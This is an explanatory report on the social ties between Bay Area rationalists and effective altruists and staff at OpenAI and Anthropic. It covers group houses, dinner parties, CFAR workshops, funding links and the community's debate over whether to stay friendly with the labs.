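# Social ties between Bay Area rationalists and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic

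## Who the rationalists are and how their ties to the labs can be studied

The rationalist community formed around the website LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence. Its members try to reason with less bias, often by putting numbers on their beliefs, and many worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. Since the late 2000s, much of the community has lived, worked and socialised in Berkeley and San Francisco. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, developed in the same area. Both are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models, and some rationalists have founded, funded, worked for or evaluated them.

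Critics accuse this circle of insularity, saying it hires, believes, funds and protects its own members over outsiders. To judge that charge, we need to know roughly who belongs to the circle, how big it is next to the labs, and what would count as proof.

### Three groups that overlap

Rationalists share a body of texts and a social life that grew out of them. The central text is The Sequences, a long series of essays in which Yudkowsky taught readers to examine their beliefs using statistics and probability. Cade Metz's *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (The New York Times, 2025) describes a weekly evening in Berkeley at which people still meet to read and discuss it. Yudkowsky also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel of some 660,000 words whose hero investigates magic scientifically. In LessWrong's 2023 community census, 28% of respondents said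 the novel had led them to the site, more than named any other route.

Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. An effective altruist may give a tenth of her salary to malaria charities and have no opinion about AI. But many effective altruists have concluded that protecting humanity from AI is the best use of their money or careers, and this is where the two movements overlap. In the 2023 census, 28% of respondents said they were effective altruists, 35% chose "sorta" and 37% said no.

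AI safety is a field of work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. People enter the field by doing that work. A university researcher who has never read The Sequences can spend a career in it, and many rationalists and effective altruists never work in it.

The rationalists are the hardest group to define, partly because prominent people avoid the name. The New York Times listed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, among those whom rationalist ideas have influenced. It added that such industry leaders do not call themselves rationalists, often because the label has attracted ridicule. Whether Amodei belongs to the overlap therefore depends on whether one defines membership by influence, friendship or self-description.

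### From MIRI to Anthropic

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to bring AI about sooner. He changed his mind after studying the dangers, and the institute turned to preventing a catastrophe. It later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and settled in Berkeley. The Sequences came out in the late 2000s, and LessWrong opened in 2009. Yudkowsky was already in the Bay Area by then, and readers who wanted to meet in person joined him there. Many of them lived in group houses, which are homes shared by several unrelated adults who chose one another for common interests.

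Rationalists had contact with AI companies as early as 2010, when Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, a British AI start-up, to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Google bought DeepMind for $650 million less than four years later. In 2012 a group of rationalists set up the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. The first international EA summit took place in 2013 in an Oakland group house. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, promising a safer route to advanced AI than Google's. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic.

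Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, later became the largest funder of AI safety work, mainly with the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI safety organisations began sharing a Berkeley office called Constellation. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, turned a former Berkeley hotel into Lighthaven, a venue for rationalist and AI events.

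### How many people

Nobody keeps a membership roll, so every figure for the community is a poor proxy. The LessWrong census drew 166 responses in 2009, 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. These totals mostly reflect how much effort went into running and advertising the census, since the community's size could not have changed that much that quickly. In 2023 the organiser tested this by having the census posted in one place after another and counting the new responses each time.

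A looser circle reads Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and the best-known rationalist writer after Yudkowsky. In *ACX Survey Results 2024* he thanked 5,981 people for taking part, though a reader of the blog may have no other link to his friends. Traffic on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, is a rough guide to the size of that movement. A member of the Forum's team who signs as Sarah reported 4,500 logged-in users a month and 13,700 over a year.

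McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the AI safety field in 2022 had about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in other work. The estimates rely on guesses about what fraction of each organisation's staff works on safety. McAleese allowed that some of the guesses in the 2025 update may be too high, while a reader commenting on the analysis thought the total was probably much too low.

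Only a small share of rationalists could plausibly have social ties to lab staff. Half the respondents to the 2023 census lived in the United States. When asked whether they met other members in person as part of everyday life, 73% said no, 15% said sometimes and 12%, or 66 people, said all the time. Those 66 people did not necessarily live in the Bay Area.

Staff counts for the labs are more reliable. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) gives counts for both labs in 2023. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) relays a Financial Times report on OpenAI's staff in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives later figures for Anthropic, taken from the registration filing for the company's stock market listing.

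| Lab | Early 2023 | Later in 2023 | End of 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | no figure | about 4,500, with a plan for 8,000 by year's end |
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | about 940 | about 5,300 (30 September) |

In early 2023 the two labs together employed about 460 people, fewer than answered the LessWrong census later that year and not many more than McAleese's count for the whole AI safety field. Head counts alone therefore don't limit how much of the staff could have been rationalists at the time. By 2026 the labs had at least 9,800 employees between them. About 16% of census respondents in 2023 worked in AI or studied it. If the same share held among Alexander's 5,981 respondents, that would be roughly 930 people, and even if they all worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would make up less than a tenth of the staff. Survey respondents are not the whole community,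 so this gives only an order of magnitude, but it is hard to see how rationalists could make up a large part of either workforce today.

A small share of the staff can still hold much of the power. Even if all 85 people who worked at Anthropic at the start of 2023 had stayed, they would now be under 2% of its employees, but they would include the founders. Personal ties from 2021 may matter more than those among today's five thousand employees.

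### Overlap, transmission and changed decisions

A tie here means a documented link between two people: a shared home, a family relationship, a friendship, a former job, a grant or an office. Arguments about the community and the labs often mix up three claims. The first is that the groups overlap. The second is that ties led to transmission, meaning that something such as a job candidate, trust or information passed from one person to another. The third and most ambitious is that a tie changed a decision, so that a lab, a funder or a board would have acted differently without it.

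Overlap is easy to establish with a list of names and evidence that each person belongs to both groups, or with a count if the claim is about proportions. But overlap has an obvious explanation that doesn't depend on social ties. People who fear AI and want to examine it up close would end up at a handful of companies even if they had no friends there, because few other places have the resources. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. In the same article, Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that academic computer science is not set up to support work on that scale, and a researcher, Krueger, was quoted on the widespread feeling that anyone who wants to study the best models has to go into industry.

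Showing that something passed through a social tie requires a record of it, such as a referral, an introduction, a message, or a participant's account of how she got the job. The movement of people is the easiest to trace. For example, the Machine Learning Alignment and Theory Scholars program (MATS) is a training scheme with a summer session at Lighthaven. The New York Times reported that leading researchers at companies like Anthropic often choose the applicants, and that the program can lead to jobs at AI companies. Sonia Joseph, a researcher at McGill University and Meta who spent a summer there, told the paper that gatherings like it matter more than academia for getting into AI safety. This is good evidence of a channel between the community's premises and the labs, but it doesn't show whether the researchers chose applicants out of friendship or for their talent. Trust is much harder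 to trace than people, since it rarely leaves a record until somebody acts on it or writes about regretting it.

Showing that a social tie changed a decision means showing what would have happened without the tie, and very little evidence bears on that directly. The best evidence would be a document from the time giving the decision-maker's reasons, or a comparison with similar applicants who lacked the tie. If neither exists, researchers have to rely on the decision-maker's testimony, and that person may not know whether the tie mattered or may not want to say.

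Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel shows the gap between documenting a tie and knowing its effect. The overlap is plain, and so is the transmission, because the founders met an investor through him. The New York Times wrote that the introduction helped to get the company off the ground. Even so, without Thiel, DeepMind might have failed, or it might have found another backer within months. Deciding between these would require knowing which other investors the founders were talking to in 2010 and on what terms.

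Social ties can also work against the people they connect, because someone close to a person can learn reasons to distrust them that a stranger would never hear. The OpenAI directors who briefly removed Altman in 2023 had links to the rationalist and EA movements, as did many of the people around them. A study that looked only for favours would miss such cases.

### The available evidence and its biases

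Much of what the public knows comes from reporters who visited. They have an outsider's view and can ask several people the same question, but they see what their hosts let them see. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, turned down a request from The New York Times to tour Lighthaven. Reporters also need a story, and Metz's was that the community resembles a religion. He put the comparison to a theologian and to a Harvard chaplain who came close to calling the community a cult. He also gave space to Joseph, who described a welcoming place for lonely teenagers. Such reporting is good evidence of what the rooms look like and who was in them on a given evening, but not of how typical that evening was.

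First-person posts on LessWrong, the EA Forum and personal blogs are much more detailed. The writers were present, often give dates, and face commenters who were also there. But they choose what to tell, sometimes years later, and people with a grievance or a reputation to defend have the most reason to write. Rationalists also write far more about their own social lives than most professional circles do. Former classmates or colleagues who staff other technology companies may have equally close ties but write almost nothing about them, so the rationalists may look more unusual than they are.

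Funders sometimes publish a relationship disclosure, a statement of personal ties between the funder's staff and a grant recipient. These disclosures are good evidence that a tie exists, because a funder gains little by inventing an embarrassing one. But they cover only grants, and only the ties that the funder thought worth declaring. Labs have no comparable custom of disclosing their staff's personal ties to the people they hire.

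Legal and property records are exact about some facts, such as prices. The New York Times used property records to report that the Lighthaven site cost $16.5 million. It relied on a legal complaint for the source of the money, and a complaint is one side's allegation until the other side admits it or a court rules. Such records also exist only where someone bought property, sued or went bankrupt, so they over-represent disputes.

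Only surveys could in principle show how common these ties are, and none has done so. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 36% of respondents were in for-profit work. By professional field, 35% were in practical computing and 16% in AI. The work questions did not cover employers' names. Polls at invitation-only AI safety meetings are weaker evidence still, because the organisers may choose guests partly for their views.

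Even if a survey asked the right question, its organizers might not be able to publish the answers, because readers could identify individuals in a small group of respondents at a named lab. Before releasing the data described in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025*, Alexander rounded ages to the nearest ten years, capped incomes at $1 million and removed every country with fewer than ten respondents to prevent this kind of identification.

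A survey of the community could estimate the share of rationalists who work at OpenAI or Anthropic, but not the share of those labs' staff who are rationalists. A sizeable share of rationalists could work at a lab and still be a tiny share of its staff, while at a young company of 85 people, a tiny share of rationalists could be a sizeable share of the staff. Estimating the share of staff who are rationalists would require asking the labs' employees, and no public survey of them on this point appears to exist.

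There is no representative map of the network, and the documented cases cannot substitute for one. Each became public because a funder disclosed a grant, a board fell out with its chief executive, or somebody resigned or alleged mistreatment. Nobody had a reason to write about a friendship that led to an uneventful hire or to no hire at all. The documented cases can show that something passed through a tie, and occasionally that it changed a decision, but they cannot show how often either happened at the two companies since OpenAI's founding in 2015.

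## Group houses and dinner parties in Berkeley and San Francisco

Andrew Marantz's *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* (The New Yorker, 2024) is the fullest account by an outsider of how rationalists and lab staff mix socially. Marantz spent time in the Bay Area with people who think AI may destroy humanity, and he describes a small scene in which they often know the people building it. He traces that scene back to a house in Santa Clara where people around Yudkowsky's institute lived in the late 2000s. It later settled in Berkeley, in group houses with names like the Bailey and Event Horizon.

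Katja Grace is an Australian researcher who used to work for Yudkowsky and went on to lead research at AI Impacts, a nonprofit that studies how AI may develop. Around 2015 she listed the people she most wanted to live with and invited them to start a house, which became the Bailey. By 2017 four rationalist houses stood close together on one Berkeley street, and their residents were looking for tenants for four more nearby. The Bay Area rationalist scene then had a few hundred people. A typical house had three to five residents, mostly in their twenties or early thirties, with private bedrooms and a shared kitchen and living room.

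### Why people lived together

The most obvious reason to share a house was rent. Three of the houses on offer in 2017 listed prices, which worked out at between $1,030 and $1,100 a month per bedroom. Rent mattered to people on nonprofit salaries, and to many others who had no interest in AI. Ruiz and You interviewed more than a dozen residents and organisers of shared houses around the Bay for *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* (2024), which mentions a spreadsheet that tracks 50 such houses. They cited high rents as a reason for sharing, along with San Francisco's old Victorian mansions, which have many bedrooms and large common rooms. Residents also save by buying food in bulk and sharing the work of running a home.

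Some people wanted help with children. At Treehouse, a San Francisco household that Ruiz and You visited, six adults lived with three children in a house set up for people who foster together. Winter Ku, one of its founders, said that residents spent a lot of time settling conflicts, especially over how their behaviour affected the children. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote that living in a group house had been important for her family's well-being during the pandemic and parental leave, though she thought the benefits shrank somewhat once the children left less time for socialising. Her experience suggests why a well-paid researcher might still choose to share a home, although it is not specific to the Bay Area.

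Rationalists also shared houses because they liked talking to each other. Grace wanted housemates who were interesting and odd in ways that suited her, and conversation at the Bailey ran from gossip to AI to plans for improving the world. This made the houses more selective than ordinary flatshares. In some of the houses that Ruiz and You describe, a prospective member sublets for up to a few months before the residents vote. During that time, a dozen people can learn whether she pays on time, keeps promises and handles an argument well. An employer would struggle to learn as much from an interview, and a job applicant who has never lived with anyone in the circle can't offer the same evidence.

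Some OpenAI staff lived in shared houses that had no rationalist identity. The Archive, a house near Dolores Park in San Francisco, published an undated list of 19 residents, four of whom gave OpenAI as a current or former workplace. They included Tom Brown and Ben Mann, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who later joined it. Mann had also worked at MIRI. The other residents included an oceanographer, a chemical biologist and the co-founder of a company that sells insects as food. The house's page lists its values as curiosity, reliability, intentionality and benevolence, and does not mention rationalism.

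The list is good evidence of overlap but weak evidence that sharing a home affected who left OpenAI for Anthropic, because Brown, Mann and Askell all worked at OpenAI and could have come to trust each other there.

### What people exchanged over dinner

Marantz saw the scene most closely at Grace's apartment, in a former machinist's factory in West Berkeley. At her dinners, current and former lab researchers met nonprofit staff and forecasters, people who estimate the probability of future events. Guests talked about how fast AI would improve, who was looking for work or hiring, and which people in the field they trusted. They also compared their "p(doom)", the community's shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity or do something about as bad.

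People may speak more carefully with a reporter at the table, so Grace's own writing is a useful second source. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) reconstructs a typical argument with her friends. She tells them that nobody has a reason to race if the prize is mutual death. They reply that there is some hope of surviving, that the other side will build the technology anyway, and that its values are probably worse. She asks whether foreign values would lead to a worse future than local ones. They answer that a foolish winner might lock in bad values permanently. She concludes that she can't settle the matter in her head and will need to work it out on paper.

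Grace had been having such conversations for months, and her impression was that people moved towards her view as she argued with them in person. If she is right, these conversations changed some of her friends' minds about whether to oppose AI development. Her impression is weak evidence, because she had no comparison group and the same friends were also reading the news in a year when AI systems improved quickly.

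Forecasts are the easiest of these exchanges to trace because they were often published. Grace surveyed machine learning researchers and reported in 2022 that the median respondent put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%. A lab researcher could read that figure online without knowing anybody in Berkeley. But news of an unadvertised job or a warning about a manager reaches only the people somebody thinks to tell, and it usually leaves no record. If the dinners gave insiders an advantage, it probably came more from this sort of information than from the estimates of doom the scene is known for.

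### How a household became AI Impacts

According to AI Impacts, Grace and Paul Christiano founded it in 2014. Christiano, a researcher, later worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety nonprofit. The two began with an experiment in comparing charitable causes by setting out structured arguments and revising them through discussion, then narrowed the project to AI. Marantz reports that two of their six roommates were among the organisation's early employees.

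A new nonprofit with little money needs people who will accept low pay and uncertain work. The founders already lived with people who cared about the subject and whose abilities they had watched for months. They did not need to advertise, so a stranger with equal ability had no way to compete for the job and would probably never have learned that it existed. There is no public evidence on whether the founders looked elsewhere first, so the case shows that a social tie led to a job, but not that someone else would otherwise have got it.

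AI Impacts, a small project that began among housemates, was based at MIRI. Its past contributors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, and Christiano had also moved on to a frontier lab. Christiano came to share a house with Dario Amodei and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, which mattered when Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017.

Hiring housemates was not unique to rationalists, since young organisations in San Francisco often hire people the founders know. Two residents on the Archive's list, Kanjun Qiu and Josh Albrecht, had co-founded Sourceress, a recruiting company, and a third resident worked there. But it matters more at AI Impacts than at a recruiting company if everyone on the staff shares the same friends and assumptions, because AI Impacts' surveys and forecasts inform arguments about how dangerous the labs' work is.

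### Scott Alexander's "fossil fuel community"

By 2022 some members of the community found the friendliness strange. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, wrote that AI safety works as if oil companies and environmental activists all belonged to one "fossil fuel community". Exxon would work on "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace on "fossil fuel safety". Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron, and they would all go to the same parties.

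The comparison depends on separating safety work from capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. Alexander observed that two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two largest capabilities companies. He also noted that people worried about AI had founded the leading labs, and that rationalists and effective altruists had supplied most of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in 2022.

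He began with the case for hostility. Many safety researchers believe that advanced AI could end the world, that nobody yet knows how to control it, and that delay offers the best chance of learning how. People who believe this might at least stop congratulating friends on new capabilities projects. They could also campaign for regulation, which had largely halted genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in the United States.

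Alexander still favored staying friendly. He argued that a shaming campaign would most hurt the companies that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to firms like Facebook that cared less about safety. He asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to build it in 2044. He admitted he had made up both dates and that a delay of thirty years instead of four might change the answer.

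Alexander also valued the friendship because the labs paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Most AI researchers felt neutral or positive about safety, but he thought open conflict might make them see its advocates as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might also agree to stopgap measures. He knew of a team that was trying to get the labs to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and the labs were listening. He found the argument for turning on the companies "pretty slim" by comparison.

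Grace disputed that pushing for slower progress would be "defecting" against friends. She argued that many AI researchers think the technology could be catastrophic and presumably don't want to die, so caution serves their interests too, and that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. She allowed that the labs might retaliate against critics, but thought people should then say that they fear punishment instead of talking as though criticism were a betrayal. She also asked who "we" meant. Even if safety researchers could not risk offending the labs, billions of other people have a stake in the outcome and no such friendships to protect.

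She answered the argument about racing with a game. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Building is always the better choice. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units. The expected results are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
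|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Each player's best move is now to do whatever the other does. If both are confident the other will hold back, neither has any reason to build. Grace did not claim that these numbers describe the real world. She argued that people who invoke a race have usually not checked whether they are in one, and that talking to a rival may do more good than trying to win. Alexander's preference for a friendly lab in the lead also assumes that the lab would know how to make its system safe, and Grace thought there was a real possibility that it would not.

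Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, explained the shared parties differently. He thought safety and capabilities researchers mix because they want the same future. Both groups hope for a technological utopia and think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, is the best tool for reaching it. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to make that AI share human values. Most environmentalists have no such agreement with oil companies, so a closer comparison would be an environmentalist who accepts fossil fuels and works on safer pipelines. It would not be surprising if she attended oil industry parties or founded a fracking company.

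If Heninger is right, much of the movement between the community and the labs would have happened without the dinners, because the shared belief produces both the friendships and the careers. The friendships could still have an effect of their own, since people who meet because they agree may become reluctant to criticise each other once they are friends.

*What just happened?*, a later post by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, is about that reluctance. The writer blames the community's failure to challenge the labs on an extreme fear of publicly criticising powerful people and a habit of assuming good faith. Sam Altman, and to a lesser extent Dario Amodei, got the benefit of the doubt for years. As evidence, the writer describes rereading an old post that discussed whether to criticise AI companies and finding their own strong vote against it. They think they voted that way because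 they feared the community would alienate OpenAI.

This is one person's memory of one vote, and a current or future employee has motives to protect a company that a friend at a dinner party does not have. But the testimony is unusually direct, since the writer has nothing to gain from the admission. It also exposes a gap in Alexander's reasoning, because he considered how friendship might help safety advocates influence the labs but gave little weight to how the labs might influence them in return.

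Others in the community disagreed about how to treat people who had already taken lab jobs. In an EA Forum thread, *Agrippa's Shortform*, one participant was glad that careful researchers worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and thought ostracising them would be a huge mistake. Another agreed that insiders seemed useful, but found it hard to imagine what a well-meaning physicist inside the Manhattan Project could have done to reduce the danger of nuclear war. The thread also included the argument that shunning might hurt the people who do it more than the people they shun, because the safety community is much smaller than the capabilities community.

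By March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, some people had become more critical of the AI industry. In a comment on Akash (2023), *[Linkpost] Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, Geoffrey Miller urged effective altruists to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry" and treat companies that did not take extinction seriously as the actual source of the danger.

### San Francisco's hacker houses

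Press coverage of AI workers who live together is often about hacker houses, a different kind of household. These are shared homes meant to help people who are starting technology companies do their work. Ruiz and You describe an early example, Mission Control, where in 2016 residents aged 18 to 23 paid $950 to $1,450 a month and slept on mattresses on the floor. Recent ones are more comfortable. Hacker Fellowship Zero (HF0) houses founders for three months in a former archbishop's mansion and pays for female founders to freeze their eggs. AGI House holds weekly hackathons that have attracted Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Some houses provide computing power for training language models.

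Residents of rationalist houses usually chose each other for company and hoped to stay. HF0 selects founders for a fixed term, and its residents follow the market. Most now work on AI, but a few years earlier many were building cryptocurrency projects. Yudkowsky's readers were living together and worrying about AI more than a decade before it became profitable.

Investors also play a much larger part in hacker houses. Jemima McEvoy's *Inside the AI Era's Favorite Hacker Houses*, in The Information, quotes Amber Yang, a partner at Lightspeed Venture Partners, who keeps up with these communities to spot talent before anyone else. Friends' recommendations and shared meals may help people find jobs in both settings. Hacker houses advertise this benefit, though, and nobody expects residents to be neutral about each other's companies. Rationalist houses have included people whose work is to judge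 or criticise AI labs, so their friendships attract more suspicion.

Some San Francisco houses fit neither description. Jason Benn, who is listed as a resident of the Archive, later founded the Neighborhood, a nonprofit that supports group living within a square mile of the city. He told Ruiz and You that he was keen to avoid any association with AI hacker houses. Four of his former or current housemates had worked at OpenAI. A visiting journalist could have described the Archive as an AI house or, just as easily, as a house for people who like climbing, meditation and building things.

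### Whether lab staff still live this way

Nobody appears to have published a count of OpenAI or Anthropic employees in group houses, for the 2010s or today. Reporting from 2026 is mostly about how their money affects the housing market. Pho (2026), in *A $65K job at Anthropic becomes a flashpoint in S.F's affordability crisis*, describes Anthropic employees who were about to become rich from their shares, which was expected to push up rents. Maxwell (2026), in *The 'AI Elite' Are Making Even Six-Figure-Earning SF Tech Workers...*, relays a New York Times report on other technology workers who can no longer compete for apartments.

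Lab employees with valuable shares therefore have much less need to split the rent than they did in 2017, while their friends at nonprofits probably have more. If housing costs were the main reason the old households stayed together, lab staff would probably have moved out. Those who lived there for company or for help with children would have less reason to leave. The people who filled the houses in the 2010s are also older now. Benn said in 2024 that group living suits those who want to meet dozens or hundreds of new people a year. He had become more interested in private homes with shared spaces, such as a row of family houses whose owners have taken down the fences between their gardens.

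Hacker houses still appeal to founders, even at current prices. In *There is no ceiling*, Neely (2026) describes an AI founder just out of Stanford who wanted to buy one for his team in Potrero Hill, next to the district where OpenAI is based. He offered 30% over the asking price in cash but did not get the house. Homes in the neighbourhood were selling for 42% over asking.

Group houses for people with a common cause still exist. *The EA case for an EA Group House* (Baik, 2026) draws on experience in New York and San Francisco. Baik had lived in about four group houses before starting two that leaned towards effective altruism, and encouraged others to do the same. In the comments on the EA Forum, one reader asked where to find housemates in San Francisco who cared about doing good or about rationality, and knew of only a Facebook group to try.

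## CFAR workshops as a route into AI safety work

It was hard to get into a rationalist group house without already knowing the residents, but a newcomer could apply for a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as CFAR's founders. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* traces the idea to 2011. Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to look for a solution. AI was therefore part of the project from the start, although ordinary workshops were mostly about participants' own work, habits and decisions.

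CFAR (2025) reports about 60 of these workshops between 2012 and early 2020. About 1,900 guests attended a CFAR programme of four and a half days or longer, but that total counts some people more than once.

### Four and a half days

A standard workshop brought together about 25 participants and a dozen or so staff and volunteers. Attending cost $3,900 in the years before 2020. In late 2013, CFAR told donors that workshops brought in more money than they cost and helped pay for the rest of the organisation. CFAR turned down some applicants. In a survey of people about to attend in 2014 and early 2015, the average age was 27 and the oldest was 43.

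Classes taught techniques that participants then tried on real problems. One was the trigger-action plan, which ties a new habit to a specific cue. Someone who keeps forgetting to exercise might decide to put on her running shoes whenever she finishes her morning coffee. Another was double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a further claim that they also disagree about and that would change either one's mind about the larger question. If one friend wants to join an AI lab's safety team and another thinks she shouldn't, they may find that their disagreement depends on whether safety staff can delay a dangerous product, and they can then look for evidence about that.

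Goal factoring means listing an activity's benefits and drawbacks, then looking for other ways to get each benefit. Benya Fallenstein used it on her career. She had done research with MIRI while at the University of Vienna, but working at MIRI full-time felt untenable to her. In a set of case studies, CFAR (2017) describes a conversation she had with a staff member shortly after a workshop in July 2013. She worked out why leaving her doctoral programme felt so bad, decided she could fix the drawbacks, and went to MIRI.

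Guests talked into the evenings, and the staff arranged the programme to help them make friends. Guests worked in pairs, gave short talks and got flashcards with everyone's names and faces. In CFAR's fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, Salamon recalled that many guests said they had made friends at the workshops for the first time since college, a decade or more earlier. She also thought guests became able, at least briefly, to question things they had taken for granted, such as their careers.

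It is less clear that the friendships lasted. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) compared participants' answers before a workshop with their answers about a year later, and found no significant change in their satisfaction with their friendships or in their level of social support. These averages could still obscure a few important friendships, any one of which could be enough to lead to a job offer.

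Workshop participants could stay in touch through a mailing list, alumni reunions and workshops, or volunteering. Eric Rogstad met Alexei Andreev at the 2014 reunion and later co-founded Arbital with him, an online discussion platform that Yudkowsky advised. Andreev said the project needed people with both technical skill and closely shared values, which made recruits hard to find. An alumni network is an obvious place to look for such people, and all four members of the Arbital team had attended CFAR workshops.

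### Programmes aimed at AI

CFAR also ran programmes for people it hoped would work on AI safety. One was the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week training for prospective researchers that MIRI paid for. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematics student at UCLA who had already made progress on some of MIRI's research problems, attended in 2015 while deciding between MIRI and an academic post. He chose MIRI, finished his doctorate in five months and started that December. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another participant, had assumed he needed several more years of education before he could contribute. He left believing he could start straight away, and became a research associate at MIRI.

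Over three weeks of everyday contact, MIRI could get to know possible recruits and see how they thought before offering anyone a job.

In September 2016 CFAR held a workshop for machine learning researchers, meant to make them think more carefully about the effects of AI. CFAR later found it hard to tell whether this had worked. According to Timelines Wiki, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also gave CFAR a grant of $111,757 for a workshop for AI students. FLI is a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, and four of its five founders had attended CFAR workshops. Their attendance is a clear tie between funder and recipient, but it doesn't show that they favoured CFAR's application.

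AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a workshop that CFAR ran with MIRI from 2018, reached further outside the community. Several times a year, about 15 people spent four days at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes a mixture of reasoning techniques and discussion of AI, including forecasting and researchers' competing ideas about where the technical problems lie. According to CFAR's *May Newsletter*, applicants did not need experience with AI risk or rationality. CFAR also used some of the teaching material developed there in its ordinary workshops. As of 2023, MIRI had no more of these events planned.

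Much of the money behind these programmes came from a few funders. By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given CFAR over $3.5 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund over $1.6 million and Effective Altruism Funds over $300,000. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a three-year grant of $3.75 million, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI expected to spend most of it on salaries, but the grant was for general support, so it would also have made training easier to pay for.

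### The dispute over CFAR's purpose

In *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) announced that CFAR would concentrate on the fairly small number of people working on threats to humanity's survival. She listed AI researchers and students who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing careers, and enthusiasts who wanted to understand how thinking works. She thought poor collective thinking held AI safety back more than a shortage of supporters did.

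She also promised that CFAR would not try to spread its own opinions about AI. She argued that making AI safe was a research problem, and that nobody yet had opinions that would solve it if others adopted them. CFAR would instead teach people to find the truth for themselves. She called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy in which lower scores are better.

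Some readers doubted that CFAR could keep the promise. One donor, who expected to stop giving, said the staff would work almost entirely with people who worried about AI, and socialise with them too, so they would be tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that made AI look important. Another reader expected more pressure on guests to accept the community's view of AI without thinking it through. Someone who had enjoyed a workshop that May had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least presented itself that way.

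Defenders replied that CFAR had always wanted to produce people who could solve the world's biggest problems, so the announcement only narrowed an existing aim. A commenter called Academian thought it was time to use what CFAR had learned for something more direct. Salamon said that workshops for the general public would continue, partly because an independent community of rationalists was valuable and partly because CFAR still needed the revenue. Two weeks later the question came up again on Arbital, in a thread by Stephanie Zolayvar, one of the site's engineers, titled *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016). Salamon proposed the formula "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" there, but admitted that she hadn't worked out how to say it clearly.

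A workshop can honestly both teach and recruit if guests know about the recruiting and the teachers don't mind if a guest decides that AI is not her problem. The announcement helped with the first condition. It is harder to believe that CFAR met the second, given who funded it. Salamon wrote in 2025 that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 had come from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help with AI in some other way. CFAR would probably have lost most of those donors if it had taught people to reason superbly but none of them had gone into AI safety.

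### How many people changed course

CFAR surveyed its alumni in 2016 and 2017 to find out how many were doing more good because of it. Staff read each person's answers and judged whether their current path was high-impact, whether it was substantially better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. CFAR (2017) reported that 159 of its 894 alumni, or 18%, met all three criteria, and sorted them by their main type of work.

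| Main type of work | People |
|---|---|
| EA organisations and AI labs, including OpenAI and DeepMind | 19 |
| Working or collaborating with MIRI | 15 |
| CFAR and two related education programmes | 13 |
| Preparing for technical AI safety work, without a job or track record yet | 28 |
| Other careers in line with effective altruism | 27 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| Donating | 32 |
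| Other | 8 |

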